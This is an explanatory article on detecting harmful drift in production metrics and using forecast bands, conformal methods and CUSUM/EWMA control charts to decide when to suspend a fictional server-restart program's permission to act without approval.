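# Drift in production metrics as a reason to suspend an automated action

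## Permission, forecast bands and drift: the basic ideas

Many organizations let software take routine actions without asking a person first, such as restarting servers, rerouting network traffic, placing trades or flagging hospital patients for extra care. An organization normally allows this because the action did little harm in trials. But conditions can change after the trials, even if the program's code stays the same. To notice such a change, engineers watch metrics, which are quantities they measure repeatedly while a system runs, such as an error rate or a response time. If a metric moves away from its forecast and stays away, the evidence from the trials may be out of date, which can be a reason to suspend the action.

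A *licensed action* is one that software may take without case-by-case approval, because past evidence showed it to be safe under stated conditions. Its *permission* is the software's current authority to take it, including the scope, the rate and any approval needed. Permission can change from one hour to the next.

### A program that restarts servers

The example used throughout is fictional, including its numbers. A company has a program that restarts faulty servers without waiting for an engineer's approval. In trials, 2% of restarts made the fault worse. The company granted permission on that evidence and set a limit of 5%. Conditions later changed, and the rate rose to 6%.

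In the trials, 20 of every 1,000 restarts did harm. The company was prepared to accept 50, and now there are 60, although nobody has changed the program. *Drift* is a lasting change in the distribution of a metric or of the data behind it, and *harmful drift* is drift that raises the action's rate of harm above a tolerance set in advance. A rise from 2% to 4% would have been drift but not harmful drift, because the company had agreed to accept up to 5%.

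Trial evidence goes out of date in this way in any field. According to *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), both the mix of cases and the effect of the action on them must stay the same after the trial. A vaccine that worked in a randomized trial loses effectiveness as the virus mutates, even though the vaccine itself hasn't changed. This is why checks must continue after deployment. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) treats monitoring as testing that continues in the running system.

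### Inputs, relations and effects

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines concept drift as a change in the joint distribution P(X, y) of the inputs X, which a program can observe when it has to decide, and the outcome y, which it has to predict. Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), the change can be in the mix of inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in both. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a reader who follows property news while looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but the same articles remain relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the articles look the same but different ones become relevant.

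When a program acts, the outcome depends on what it does as well as on what it observes, so we also need to distinguish the effect of its action from the inputs and the relation. For the restart program, the inputs are symptoms, such as a server that stops responding or writes slowly to its disk. The relation is what a symptom indicates about the fault, and so whether a restart is a good remedy. The effect is what a restart does to a server with a given fault. Drift in any of the three can raise the harm rate from 2% to 6%.

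Suppose only two faults exist, a hung process and a failing disk, and a restart worsens 1% of hung processes and 11% of failing disks. In the trials, every unresponsive server had a hung process and every slow-writing server had a failing disk. Slow-writing servers made up 10% of the cases, so the harm rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

| Change since the trials | Share of restarts that meet a failing disk | Harm with a hung process | Harm with a failing disk | Overall harm |
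|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Inputs: slow writers rise to half of all cases | 50% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| Relation: four in nine unresponsive servers now have a failing disk | 50% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| Effect: a restart now worsens 51% of failing disks | 10% | 1% | 51% | 6% |

A chart of symptoms would reveal only drift in the inputs. If the relation or the effect has drifted, the symptoms arrive in the same proportions as in the trials, and the drift stays hidden until someone finds out how the restarts went. Gama and colleagues note that methods for drift in P(y | X) typically rely on feedback about performance. They call this "real" concept drift, a term that covers both the relation and the effect. Drift in the inputs alone is often called "virtual drift" because it leaves the correct decision for each case unchanged. That name can mislead, since in the example the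 overall rate of harm has tripled even though the program is as good as it ever was with each kind of server.

The remedy also depends on the kind of drift. If the inputs or the effect have drifted, the company can withdraw permission to restart slow-writing servers only, and the harm rate among the remaining restarts falls to 1%. If the relation has drifted, the same step leaves the rate at about 5.4%, still above the limit.

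Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem in detail. In *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation*, Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied records of 17,905 patients who had weight-loss surgery between 2005 and 2011. Over that period, the mean body mass index of each month's patients fell from 47.5 to 43.8, so a change in the measured benefit could come from changes in the patients or in the surgery. Their method estimates what one month's surgery would have achieved for another month's patients, then uses those estimates to calculate the share of the variation that the change in patients does not explain. They caution that this share may also include confounding that the records do not capture.

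*TEA-Time* (2026), a paper on applying an effect measured in one period to another, points out that such reweighting can correct for a changed population but not for a change in the effect on the same unit. Reweighting the restart trials to the new mix of symptoms would correctly predict 6% after drift in the inputs, but would still predict 2% after drift in the effect.

Randomly assigning new faulty servers to either a restart or an engineer, then comparing the outcomes, gives a more direct answer, but it can require a great many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, used random assignment to test whether a prediction influences the outcome it predicts, and derived the minimum number of cases needed in each group. Their formula gives about 185 cases per group when the rates in the two groups are 2% and 6%, and about 4,000 when they are 5% and 6%. In practice,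 more are needed, because at the minimum the expected difference only just reaches significance and a test would miss it about half the time.

Drift can also come from the program's own actions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates shifts with outside causes from shifts caused by a deployed model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls these "intrinsic" and "performative" drift and notes that they can occur together. If restarts permanently cure hung processes, failing disks will make up a growing share of the remaining faults, and the harm rate will rise because the earlier restarts succeeded. This differs from drift in the effect of a restart. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the idea of shifts caused by a model, assumes that deploying the same model on two different dates yields the same distribution of data, which rules out an effect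 that changes with time.

### One bad day and a lasting change

A single odd value is weak evidence of drift. Suppose the program makes 20 restarts a day, each with a 2% chance of harm. Even if conditions never change, three or more restarts will cause harm on about seven days in a thousand, or two or three days a year. A single day's count can also hide a real change. If the rate rose to 6%, about 29% of days would still pass without a harmful restart.

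Lu and colleagues point out that a single data instance does not contain enough information to infer a distribution, so detectors group observations into batches or windows before comparing them. Gama and colleagues list the forms a lasting change can take. It is sudden when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, and incremental when the old sensor slowly wears out. It can also be gradual, when old and new conditions alternate for a while, or recurring, when earlier conditions return. An outlier is none of these and requires no adaptation.

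Drift also excludes predictable movement. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the word only for unforeseeable change, so hotter weather every summer does not count. A sound forecast for the restart program would include the Monday peak and the holiday lull. The *forecast band* is the range around that forecast in which the metric should fall, with a stated probability, if conditions have not changed. The next section explains how to calculate one.

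### From the metric to the permission

A measurement changes what the software may do through five steps: metric, band, alarm, decision and permission. If any step fails, the software either keeps acting on outdated evidence or stops for no good reason.

The natural metric for the restart program is the share of restarts that did harm. Computing it requires an *outcome label* for each restart, which is a later finding of whether that action did good or harm. Engineers may need days to determine this, and may never investigate some restarts. In the meantime, the company can watch a *proxy metric*, a quickly available quantity that stands in for outcomes not yet known. One example is the share of servers still unresponsive ten minutes after a restart. This proxy would miss the harm if restarts began to bring servers back promptly but with damaged data.

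Even complete labels can mislead when people act on a program's output. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for patients the model rates as high risk. When the follow-up works, those patients stay out of hospital, and the model's correct warnings look like errors.

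The band can fail by being too wide, too narrow or out of date. Recalculating it often has its own risks. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of live software models of physical systems, warns that repeated resetting can introduce delay or tie the detector to an outdated reference. A band that follows the data too closely can also absorb a slow drift and never trigger an alarm.

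In the standard set-up described by Feng and colleagues, an alarm is triggered when a running statistic first exceeds a control limit. A *false alarm* is one that occurs when there has been no change of the kind in question. The *detection delay* is the number of observations, or the time, between a change and the alarm. With the same method and data, a tighter limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In control-chart theory, both are expressed through the average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm. For the restart program, every 100 restarts of delay at the 6% rate include about four more harmful ones than the company would have expected from the trials.

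A person or a rule must then determine what the alarm means. The digital-twin review stresses that a detected change does not by itself establish that a model has become unfit for its task, and that further validation is needed to settle the matter. But validation needs labels, which may be scarce when the alarm sounds. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes that if a detector reports drift but there are too few labels to retrain the model safely, the system should alert people, watch more strictly for a set period, and retrain if enough labels arrive while the detector still reports drift. This is a sensible way to handle the model, but it leaves open what the software may do in the meantime. Feng and colleagues contrast two aims of monitoring that call for different responses here. Waiting for good estimates is right if the aim is to repeat the original validation, but if the aim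 is to limit people's exposure to a faulty model, speed matters more, and a company may do better to restrict the action first and investigate afterwards.

The last link gets the least attention in the technical literature. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of practice, includes blocking unacceptable output and retraining the model among the responses to a fault. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes delegated authority itself conditional on monitoring. A breached threshold narrows the set of allowed actions, a persistent breach returns the system to a conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person to authorize each commitment. The paper presents this scheme as a design, without experiments. The scheme depends on a *fallback*, which is whatever happens in place of the licensed action when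 permission is narrowed or suspended. For the company, the fallback is a queue of faulty servers waiting for an engineer. If that queue grows faster than engineers can clear it, suspension itself does harm, even when the alarm that triggered it was false.

Suspending server restarts also stops the flow of new labels that would show whether restarts have become safe again. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* suggests an ongoing trial, in which the system keeps choosing some actions at random so that its estimate of their effects stays current. Whether a company can accept that depends on how much harm the worst restart could do.

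### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical theory can give exact results on false alarms and detection delay, including the best performance any detector could reach. These results depend on assumptions, such as independent observations or a known distribution before the change, that production data often violate.

Controlled experiments show how a detector behaves when the experimenter knows when the change began, but they lack realism. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) observes that researchers mostly evaluate detectors with synthetic shifts and one-off tests, whereas production monitoring runs continuously, covers many features and generates repeated alerts. The paper's own experiments simulate 30-day monitoring cycles, which is closer to production, but they still use a standard public dataset.

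Records from deployed monitoring are realistic, but usually nobody knows for certain when conditions changed or what would have happened if the software had continued. Laws, market rules and technical standards set out what an organization must do when a metric crosses a threshold, but a rule's existence does not prove that its threshold is a good one. Incident reports can show in detail how automation kept acting after its conditions had changed. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because people seldom write reports when an alarm stops an action in time.

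## Building a forecast band and telling when a metric has left it

To build a forecast band, an engineer needs a point forecast of the metric's next value, a record of past forecast errors, and a chosen *coverage*, the band's stated probability of containing that value. The coverage determines how often false alarms occur. At 95%, an hourly metric leaves its band by chance a little more than once a day. At 99.9%, this happens about once in six weeks, but more real changes stay inside the wider band and go undetected.

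### A band for the harm rate

The restart program's harm rate should have neither trend nor season, so its forecast is a constant 2%, the rate from the trials. Suppose the company has grown, the program now makes 100 restarts an hour, and engineers learn every outcome within the hour. The forecast is two harmful restarts per hourly batch. If the restarts are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4 restarts, or 1.4 percentage points.

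A common choice is to put the upper edge three standard deviations above the forecast, here at 2% + 3 × 1.4% = 6.2%. Counts are whole numbers, so an alarm needs at least seven harmful restarts in an hour. The lower edge would be below zero, so this band can only detect a rise.

| True harm rate | Chance of an alarm in any one hour | Mean wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.4% | 10 days |
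| 4% (drift within the company's limit) | 11% | 9 hours |
| 6% (harmful drift) | 39% | 2.5 hours |

A three-sigma edge would give one false alarm a month if errors were normally distributed, but small counts have a longer upper tail, which makes false alarms three times as frequent. At the 6% rate, the mean wait of 2.5 hours leads to about ten more harmful restarts than the company expected from the trials. Charts such as CUSUM, which add up small excesses from hour to hour, can detect a lasting shift of this size sooner.

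### Trend and season

Most proxy metrics need a forecast that moves. Brutlag (2000), in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, described one for WebTV, an internet service with over a million subscribers. It uses Holt-Winters forecasting, which adds up a baseline a, a slope b and a seasonal coefficient c. If a season contains m readings, the forecast for the next reading is

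ŷ(t+1) = a(t) + b(t) + c(t+1−m)

When the reading y(t) arrives, the software updates each part by mixing the new evidence with the old estimate:

a(t) = α[y(t) − c(t−m)] + (1−α)[a(t−1) + b(t−1)]

b(t) = β[a(t) − a(t−1)] + (1−β)b(t−1)

c(t) = γ[y(t) − a(t)] + (1−γ)c(t−m)

The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and larger values make the forecast adapt faster. The typical error d also varies with the season, because a metric that swings wildly in the evening may hardly move at 1 a.m.:

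d(t) = γ|y(t) − ŷ(t)| + (1−γ)d(t−m)

The band is ŷ(t) ± δ × d(t−m), where ŷ(t) is the forecast and d(t−m) is the typical forecast error for that hour of the week. Brutlag recommends a δ between 2 and 3. Suppose the baseline is 80 faulty servers an hour, the slope is zero and the coefficient for Monday at 10 a.m. is 25, so the forecast is 105. If forecasts for that hour have typically been off by 9, a δ of 3 gives a band from 78 to 132.

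For normal errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a δ of 2 covers roughly 89% of readings and a δ of 3 roughly 98%. With a reading every five minutes, a single metric would have about 32 chance violations a day at a δ of 2 and about 5 at a δ of 3. Brutlag's software therefore flags a metric only after several violations within a moving window, by default seven in nine readings.

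The same rule would change the restart calculation considerably. Suppose the company narrows the band to two standard deviations, so that five harmful restarts in an hour count as a violation, and requires seven violations in nine hours. If the true rate of harmful restarts stayed the same, about three nine-hour windows in a hundred million would meet that condition. If the rate rose to 4%, 1.6% of windows would meet it, and if it rose to 6%, 53% would. But no alarm could come before the seventh hour, and by then a 6% rate would have caused about 28 more harmful restarts than expected.

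### Bands from past errors

The figures for δ assume normally distributed errors, which monitoring data rarely have. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,807 series from the internal systems of Datadog, a monitoring company, with general forecasting benchmarks. The Datadog series were more skewed and less periodic, and had longer flat stretches.

An engineer can set the band without assuming a shape for the distribution of forecast errors. The engineer sorts the absolute errors of n past forecasts, using only readings that played no part in fitting the forecast. For 95% coverage, the distance from the forecast to each edge of the band is the error that 95% of them do not exceed, which is an empirical quantile.

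Conformal prediction makes a small correction to this quantile and attaches a guarantee. If ε is the accepted false-alarm rate, the edge is the k-th smallest past error, where

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee requires the new error and the old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks, so it falls within the band with probability at least k/(n+1), which is at least 1−ε. With 100 past errors and ε = 5%, k is 96 and the coverage is at least 96/101, or 95.05%. The uncorrected quantile would use the 95th error and could guarantee only 94.1%.

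The guarantee holds even if the forecast is poor, but the band will be wide. Keeping false alarms rare also requires a long history. To limit them to 0.4% an hour, as in the restart example, the company needs at least 249 past hourly errors. With fewer, k exceeds n and the band has no finite edge.

Trend, season and drift all violate exchangeability. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply an earlier result that limits the damage. If each past error i has a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate is at most

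ε + Σ w(i)D(i) / (1 + Σ w(i))

D(i) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if the new error and error i swap places. Under the bound, errors from conditions unlike those of the new error should get low weights. Since D(i) is usually unknown, the bound helps in choosing weights but doesn't give a usable false-alarm rate.

### Bands that correct their own coverage

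Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no assumption about how the data arise. Their method replaces the fixed ε with a level ε(t) that changes after every reading:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + η[ε − err(t)]

Here err(t) is 1 if the value fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside, and η is a step size. They used a target of 10% and a step of 0.005. Each miss therefore lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to widen the band, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. The level holds steady only if there are nine hits for every miss.

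They prove that ε(t) never goes below −η or above 1+η. Adding up the updates over T readings then gives

|share of misses − ε| ≤ [max(ε(1), 1−ε(1)) + η] / (Tη)

for any data whatever. With their settings, the share of misses is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 readings and within 1.8 points after 10,000, which is nearly 14 months of hourly data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal methods, because it covers only the average over the whole stream.

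Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They chose four to present in detail because a band with a fixed ε clearly failed on them. For one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed-ε band's coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive band's coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90%.

The band misses about 10% of values both before and after a crisis. That works well for anyone who wants a usable range of future volatility, but it is a problem for monitoring because counting misses no longer shows that anything has changed. The change appears instead in ε(t) and the width of the band, so an engineer who uses this method should chart those too. In the extreme case, 23 consecutive misses from a starting level of 10% push ε(t) below zero, which makes the band infinitely wide, so no value can leave it.

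Martinez Gil and colleagues adapt the weights on past errors instead. On seven collections of labelled series, with forecasts from a model called Chronos, their method had a false-positive rate of 7.7%, against 11.1% for a fixed calibration. They used the labels to choose each threshold, so the method might do worse in live monitoring. After flagging a transition, it "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which they consider an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. But if a company restored permission whenever the alarm stopped, the program would resume restarts under the same conditions that had triggered the alarm.

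### Frozen and rolling bands

Holt-Winters smoothing has the same weakness, because its forecast follows slow drift. Without the slope and seasonal terms, the method forecasts from the baseline alone. If the metric then rises by s with every reading, each forecast error equals s plus (1−α) times the previous error, so the error settles at s/α. With α = 0.1 and a reading every five minutes, the forecast trails by ten readings, or 50 minutes of drift. A metric could double over a year and never be further from its forecast than the amount it grows in 50 minutes. Adding the slope term removes most of that gap.

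A sudden jump is easier to see, but with the same α, the baseline still absorbs about 72% of it within an hour. Brutlag was looking for changes over minutes or hours, and he says trends over weeks or months are not of interest for service monitoring because a network is expected to evolve. But those slower trends can matter most when deciding whether an automated action should still be permitted.

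Suppose the harm rate climbs steadily from 2% to 6% over 40 weeks and then levels off. A frozen band keeps its forecast at 2% and its upper edge at 6.2%. A rolling band takes its centre and standard deviation from the past four weeks.

| Week | True harm rate | Frozen band: harmful restarts needed | Chance of alarm per hour | Rolling band: harmful restarts needed | Chance of alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
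| 0 | 2% | 7 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 4% | 7 | 11% | 10 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 6% | 7 | 39% | 13 | 0.7% |
| 44 | 6% | 7 | 39% | 14 | 0.3% |

The centre of the rolling band lags the true rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. By week 40, restarts do three times as much harm as in the trials, yet the rolling band triggers an alarm only about once every six days. Four weeks later, it triggers alarms less often than it did before the drift began.

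The company granted permission because trials showed a 2% harm rate, so it needs to compare today's rate with that 2%, however long ago the trials took place. A rate outside the rolling band shows only that something has changed in the past month. Even the fixed-level band that Gibbs and Candès used for comparison was rolling, since it took its past errors from the latest 1,250 trading days.

A frozen band works poorly for a metric that changes for legitimate reasons. The number of faulty servers, for example, grows with the company and will eventually leave any band based on last year's count. The company can instead freeze a rate, such as faults per 1,000 servers, or include planned growth in the frozen forecast. It should also run a rolling band for such a metric, which can catch a sudden fault that a wide frozen band would miss. The company should reset the frozen band only when it has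 new evidence, as good as the trials, that restarts are safe, and not on a schedule.

### Why actual coverage differs from stated coverage

The hourly calculation assumed independent restarts. Suppose instead that the harm rate in the trials already alternated between 1% for several days and 3% for several days, averaging 2%. Neighbouring hours would then tend to have similar rates, which is called autocorrelation. The hourly chance of seven or more harmful restarts would be 3.1% during the 3% periods and close to zero during the 1% periods. Overall, false alarms would be nearly four times as frequent as calculated, and they would come in clusters.

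One remedy is to monitor forecast errors instead of the raw metric. *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection* did this with traffic on an internet provider's backbone network, using exponential smoothing and Holt-Winters forecasts to account for seasonality and autocorrelation. It reports good detection when the forecasting method and the chart suit the data. But any pattern the forecast misses remains in the errors and can still produce clusters of alarms.

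When a public holiday falls on a Monday, a forecast with a weekly season is too high because it is based on ordinary Mondays, and the low reading may set off an alarm. With γ = 0.1, about a tenth of the gap then enters the forecast for the following Monday, making it too low. Scheduled maintenance can cause the same errors. In Brutlag's example, traffic on a router link fell to zero during planned downtime and later rose above the band, which he says the technician might consider a false positive. Engineers can give such days their own forecasts and leave them out of the regular updates.

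Missing data can hide harm. If an alarm is set to trigger at seven harmful restarts an hour but only 60 of the hour's 100 outcomes arrive, the chance of detecting a 6% rate falls from 39% to about 7%. The company should recalculate the band's edge for the number of outcomes it actually has. Recalculating still fails if the missing outcomes are the worst ones, as when a badly damaged server can no longer report. Filling gaps with estimated values keeps the forecast running, but the company should not count a metric that has stopped arriving as within its band, and the gap itself should trigger an alarm.

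Finally, someone may change the metric's definition. If the company starts to count a server as unresponsive after five minutes instead of ten, the proxy metric rises although the servers behave as before. If it stops counting restarts whose damage an automatic repair later fixed, the recorded harm rate falls, which can hide a real increase. Coverage calculated under the old definition doesn't apply to readings under the new one. The company should recompute the trial data under the new definition, or treat the band as expired if it can't.

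### Pretrained forecasting models

Classical methods such as Holt-Winters must be fitted separately to each metric, and large monitoring systems produce millions of metrics. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems still typically use such methods. They propose a time-series foundation model, a neural network that developers train once on many series and can then use to forecast an unfamiliar metric without further fitting.

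Datadog tested its model, Toto, on BOOM, a benchmark that contains the Datadog series described above. The main score rates the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better, and repeating the previous season scores 1. Toto scored 0.375, an automatically fitted ARIMA model (a standard statistical forecaster) scored 0.736, and automatic exponential smoothing scored 1.975. On point forecasts alone, exponential smoothing scored 0.842, better than repetition, so its main weakness on these data was the spread it predicted around the forecast, which determines the width of a band.

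*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from a family of larger models. The largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, had an average rank of 3.88 on BOOM, against 6.94 for the first Toto. However, the new models output only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so the widest band they give directly has 80% coverage. An hourly metric would leave that band by chance nearly five times a day. A company that wants rarer alarms must calibrate the band's edges on past errors, for example with a conformal method. Khwaja and colleagues also acknowledge that the models still have weaknesses in the tails of the distribution and at regime shifts, where an alarm matters most.

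Datadog both built these models and supplied the BOOM data. According to Cohen and colleagues, the training data came from production systems and the BOOM data from a separate staging environment, so no test data could leak into training. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026), an independent audit of the first Toto, treats the overlap between the two datasets as unknown. The new family also leads on TIME, a benchmark of recent datasets from outside Datadog, which makes leakage a less likely explanation for its results. But a good forecasting score doesn't show that a model will raise good alarms. *TelecomTS* (2025) points out that BOOM removes the absolute scale of its metrics to protect privacy, and that detecting anomalies often depends on that scale, as with processor load.

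A pretrained model's forecasts follow recent data even though its parameters stay fixed. For the BOOM tests, Khwaja and colleagues gave their models 2,048 past readings per forecast, which is less than six hours of history at one reading every ten seconds. Drift that ended a week earlier would already look normal. A band built on such forecasts is a rolling band, so a company that uses one to decide whether an automated action stays permitted also needs a frozen reference from the trials.

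## What control-chart theory says about false alarms and delay

The frozen band of the previous section is a simple *control chart*, which Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924 for monitoring factory output. Control-chart theory lets an engineer calculate how often a chart will raise a false alarm, how long it will take to detect a real change, and how much longer detection will take if false alarms are made rarer.

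### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

Let y(i) be the i-th reading minus its forecast, measured in standard deviations. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when y(i) is above 3 or below −3. It uses only the latest reading, so twenty readings in a row at 2.5 would not raise an alarm.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses. To detect a rise, it computes

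S(i) = max[0, S(i−1) + y(i) − k]

and raises an alarm when S(i) exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. It makes the sum tend downwards as long as nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops a long good period from hiding a later bad one. A second sum with the sign of y(i) reversed detects a fall.

The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart smooths the readings:

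z(i) = λy(i) + (1−λ)z(i−1)

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart raises an alarm when its smoothed value z(i) is more than L√(λ/(2−λ)) from zero. It uses the same smoothing as the Holt-Winters baseline, but its centre stays at the original forecast, so slow drift moves z(i) towards the limit.

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses a simulated series of 19 readings whose mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth. The table shows a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and an EWMA with λ = 0.25 and L = 3, which gives the EWMA a limit of 1.13. The CUSUM was at zero after the eighth reading.

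| Reading | y | y − 0.5 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 11 (first after the change) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 (alarm) | 1.17 (alarm) |

Both charts raise an alarm at the sixth reading after the change. A Shewhart chart never does, because the largest of the 19 readings, 2.6, is below its limit.

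The CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. It was last at zero at reading 10, which suggests the change began with reading 11. The mean reading since then is 1.35, somewhat above the true shift of about 1. Such estimates tend to be too high because an alarm is most likely just after a few large readings. In the restart program, engineers could use the date to identify which restarts to re-examine.

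### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of readings until an alarm. It should be large while nothing has changed and small after a change, because it then equals the mean detection delay. Page had factory inspection in mind, where false alarms waste effort and late alarms mean more scrap.

For a Shewhart chart with independent readings, the average run length is one divided by the chance of an alarm at each reading. With normally distributed readings and no change, that chance is 0.27%, which gives 370 readings. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the chance becomes 2.28% and the delay 44 readings. CUSUM and EWMA charts carry information from one reading to the next, so their run lengths require numerical methods. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives these values for charts that detect both rises and falls:

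| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart, three sigma | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so engineers often run the two together. Both charts are slow to detect very small shifts. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives delays of 281 readings for the Shewhart chart and 139 for the CUSUM.

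The best choice of λ depends on the size of the shift to be detected. For a chart that gives a false alarm every 500 readings, Lucas and Saccucci recommend a λ of about 0.12 to 0.15 for a one-sigma shift and about 0.36 for a two-sigma shift. They disagree with a proposal to choose the λ that best forecasts past data one step ahead, because the chart has to detect future shifts and past data may contain no examples of them.

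Run lengths also vary widely around their average. Lucas and Saccucci found that when nothing has changed, run lengths are nearly geometric, which means that a false alarm is about equally likely at every reading once a chart has been running for a while. With a mean of 465 readings, the chance of a false alarm is 19% within the first 100 readings and 50% within the first 322. An engineer who sees an alarm in the first week therefore cannot conclude that the limit is wrong. Any control chart will also raise a false alarm eventually, whereas the anytime-valid tests in the next section limit the chance that one ever occurs.

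A chart needs to be most sensitive just after a repair, because the repair may have failed. The textbook chapter describes a *head start*, in which the CUSUM begins at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the mean time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. A company could use a head start whenever it re-enables the restart program.

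### The smallest possible delay

In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out how much better a detector could be when readings are independent and their distribution is known before and after the change (Bartroff and Tartakovsky review his work in *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). He considered every detector whose mean time between false alarms is at least γ readings, and judged each by its *worst-case delay*, the mean delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful earlier readings. For a CUSUM, the worst moment is when the sum is at zero.

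As γ grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve approaches

log γ / D

where log is the natural logarithm and D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution f₁ from the old distribution f₀:

D = Σ f₁(x) log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

The sum is over all possible readings x. Each logarithm measures how strongly one reading favours "changed" over "unchanged", so D is the mean evidence per reading after the change, in units called nats. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the detector must require about log 10 = 2.3 more nats, which takes about 2.3/D more readings.

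Lorden showed that the CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it has the smallest possible worst-case delay for every γ (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). His proof applies to a CUSUM that adds up the log-likelihood ratios log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]. For normal readings and a one-sigma shift, these ratios equal y − 0.5, so the proof covers the chart with k = 0.5.

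In the restart example, a harmful restart is three times as likely at a 6% rate as at 2%, so it adds log 3 = 1.10 to the sum. A harmless one subtracts 0.042, and it takes about 26 of them to cancel one harmful restart. The divergence is

D = 0.06 × log(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × log(0.94/0.98) = 0.0267 nats

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays the alarm by 2.3/0.0267, or about 86 restarts. About 5 of these restarts will be harmful, compared with fewer than 2 at the trial rate. The added delay depends strongly on the size of the change. It is about 290 restarts for a rise to 4% and 27 for a rise to 10%.

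The formula is reliable for such differences but not for the total delay. For a one-sigma shift, D is 0.5, so a tenfold reduction in false alarms should add 4.6 readings to the delay. In the tables of Lucas and Saccucci, the best EWMA takes 7.0 readings to detect the shift when false alarms come every 100 readings and 11.7 when they come every 1,000, a difference of 4.7. But at γ = 465 the formula gives a total delay of 12.3 readings, while the CUSUM's delay is only 10.4. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that such a first-order estimate can be poor unless false alarms are very rare.

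The error is larger for the restart program. The hourly band from the previous section raises a false alarm about every 24,600 restarts, and for that interval log γ/D gives a delay of 378 restarts. But the band takes only about 250 restarts on average to detect a 6% rate that begins at the start of an hour, even though it isn't the best detector.

The usual guarantee about false alarms is cautious. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) states that a CUSUM with a limit of log γ has a mean time between false alarms of at least γ. A limit of 5 therefore guarantees a mean of at least e⁵, or about 148 readings, but a chart with k = 0.5 that detects only rises actually averages about 930. An engineer who calculates the actual run length can use a lower limit and detect changes sooner.

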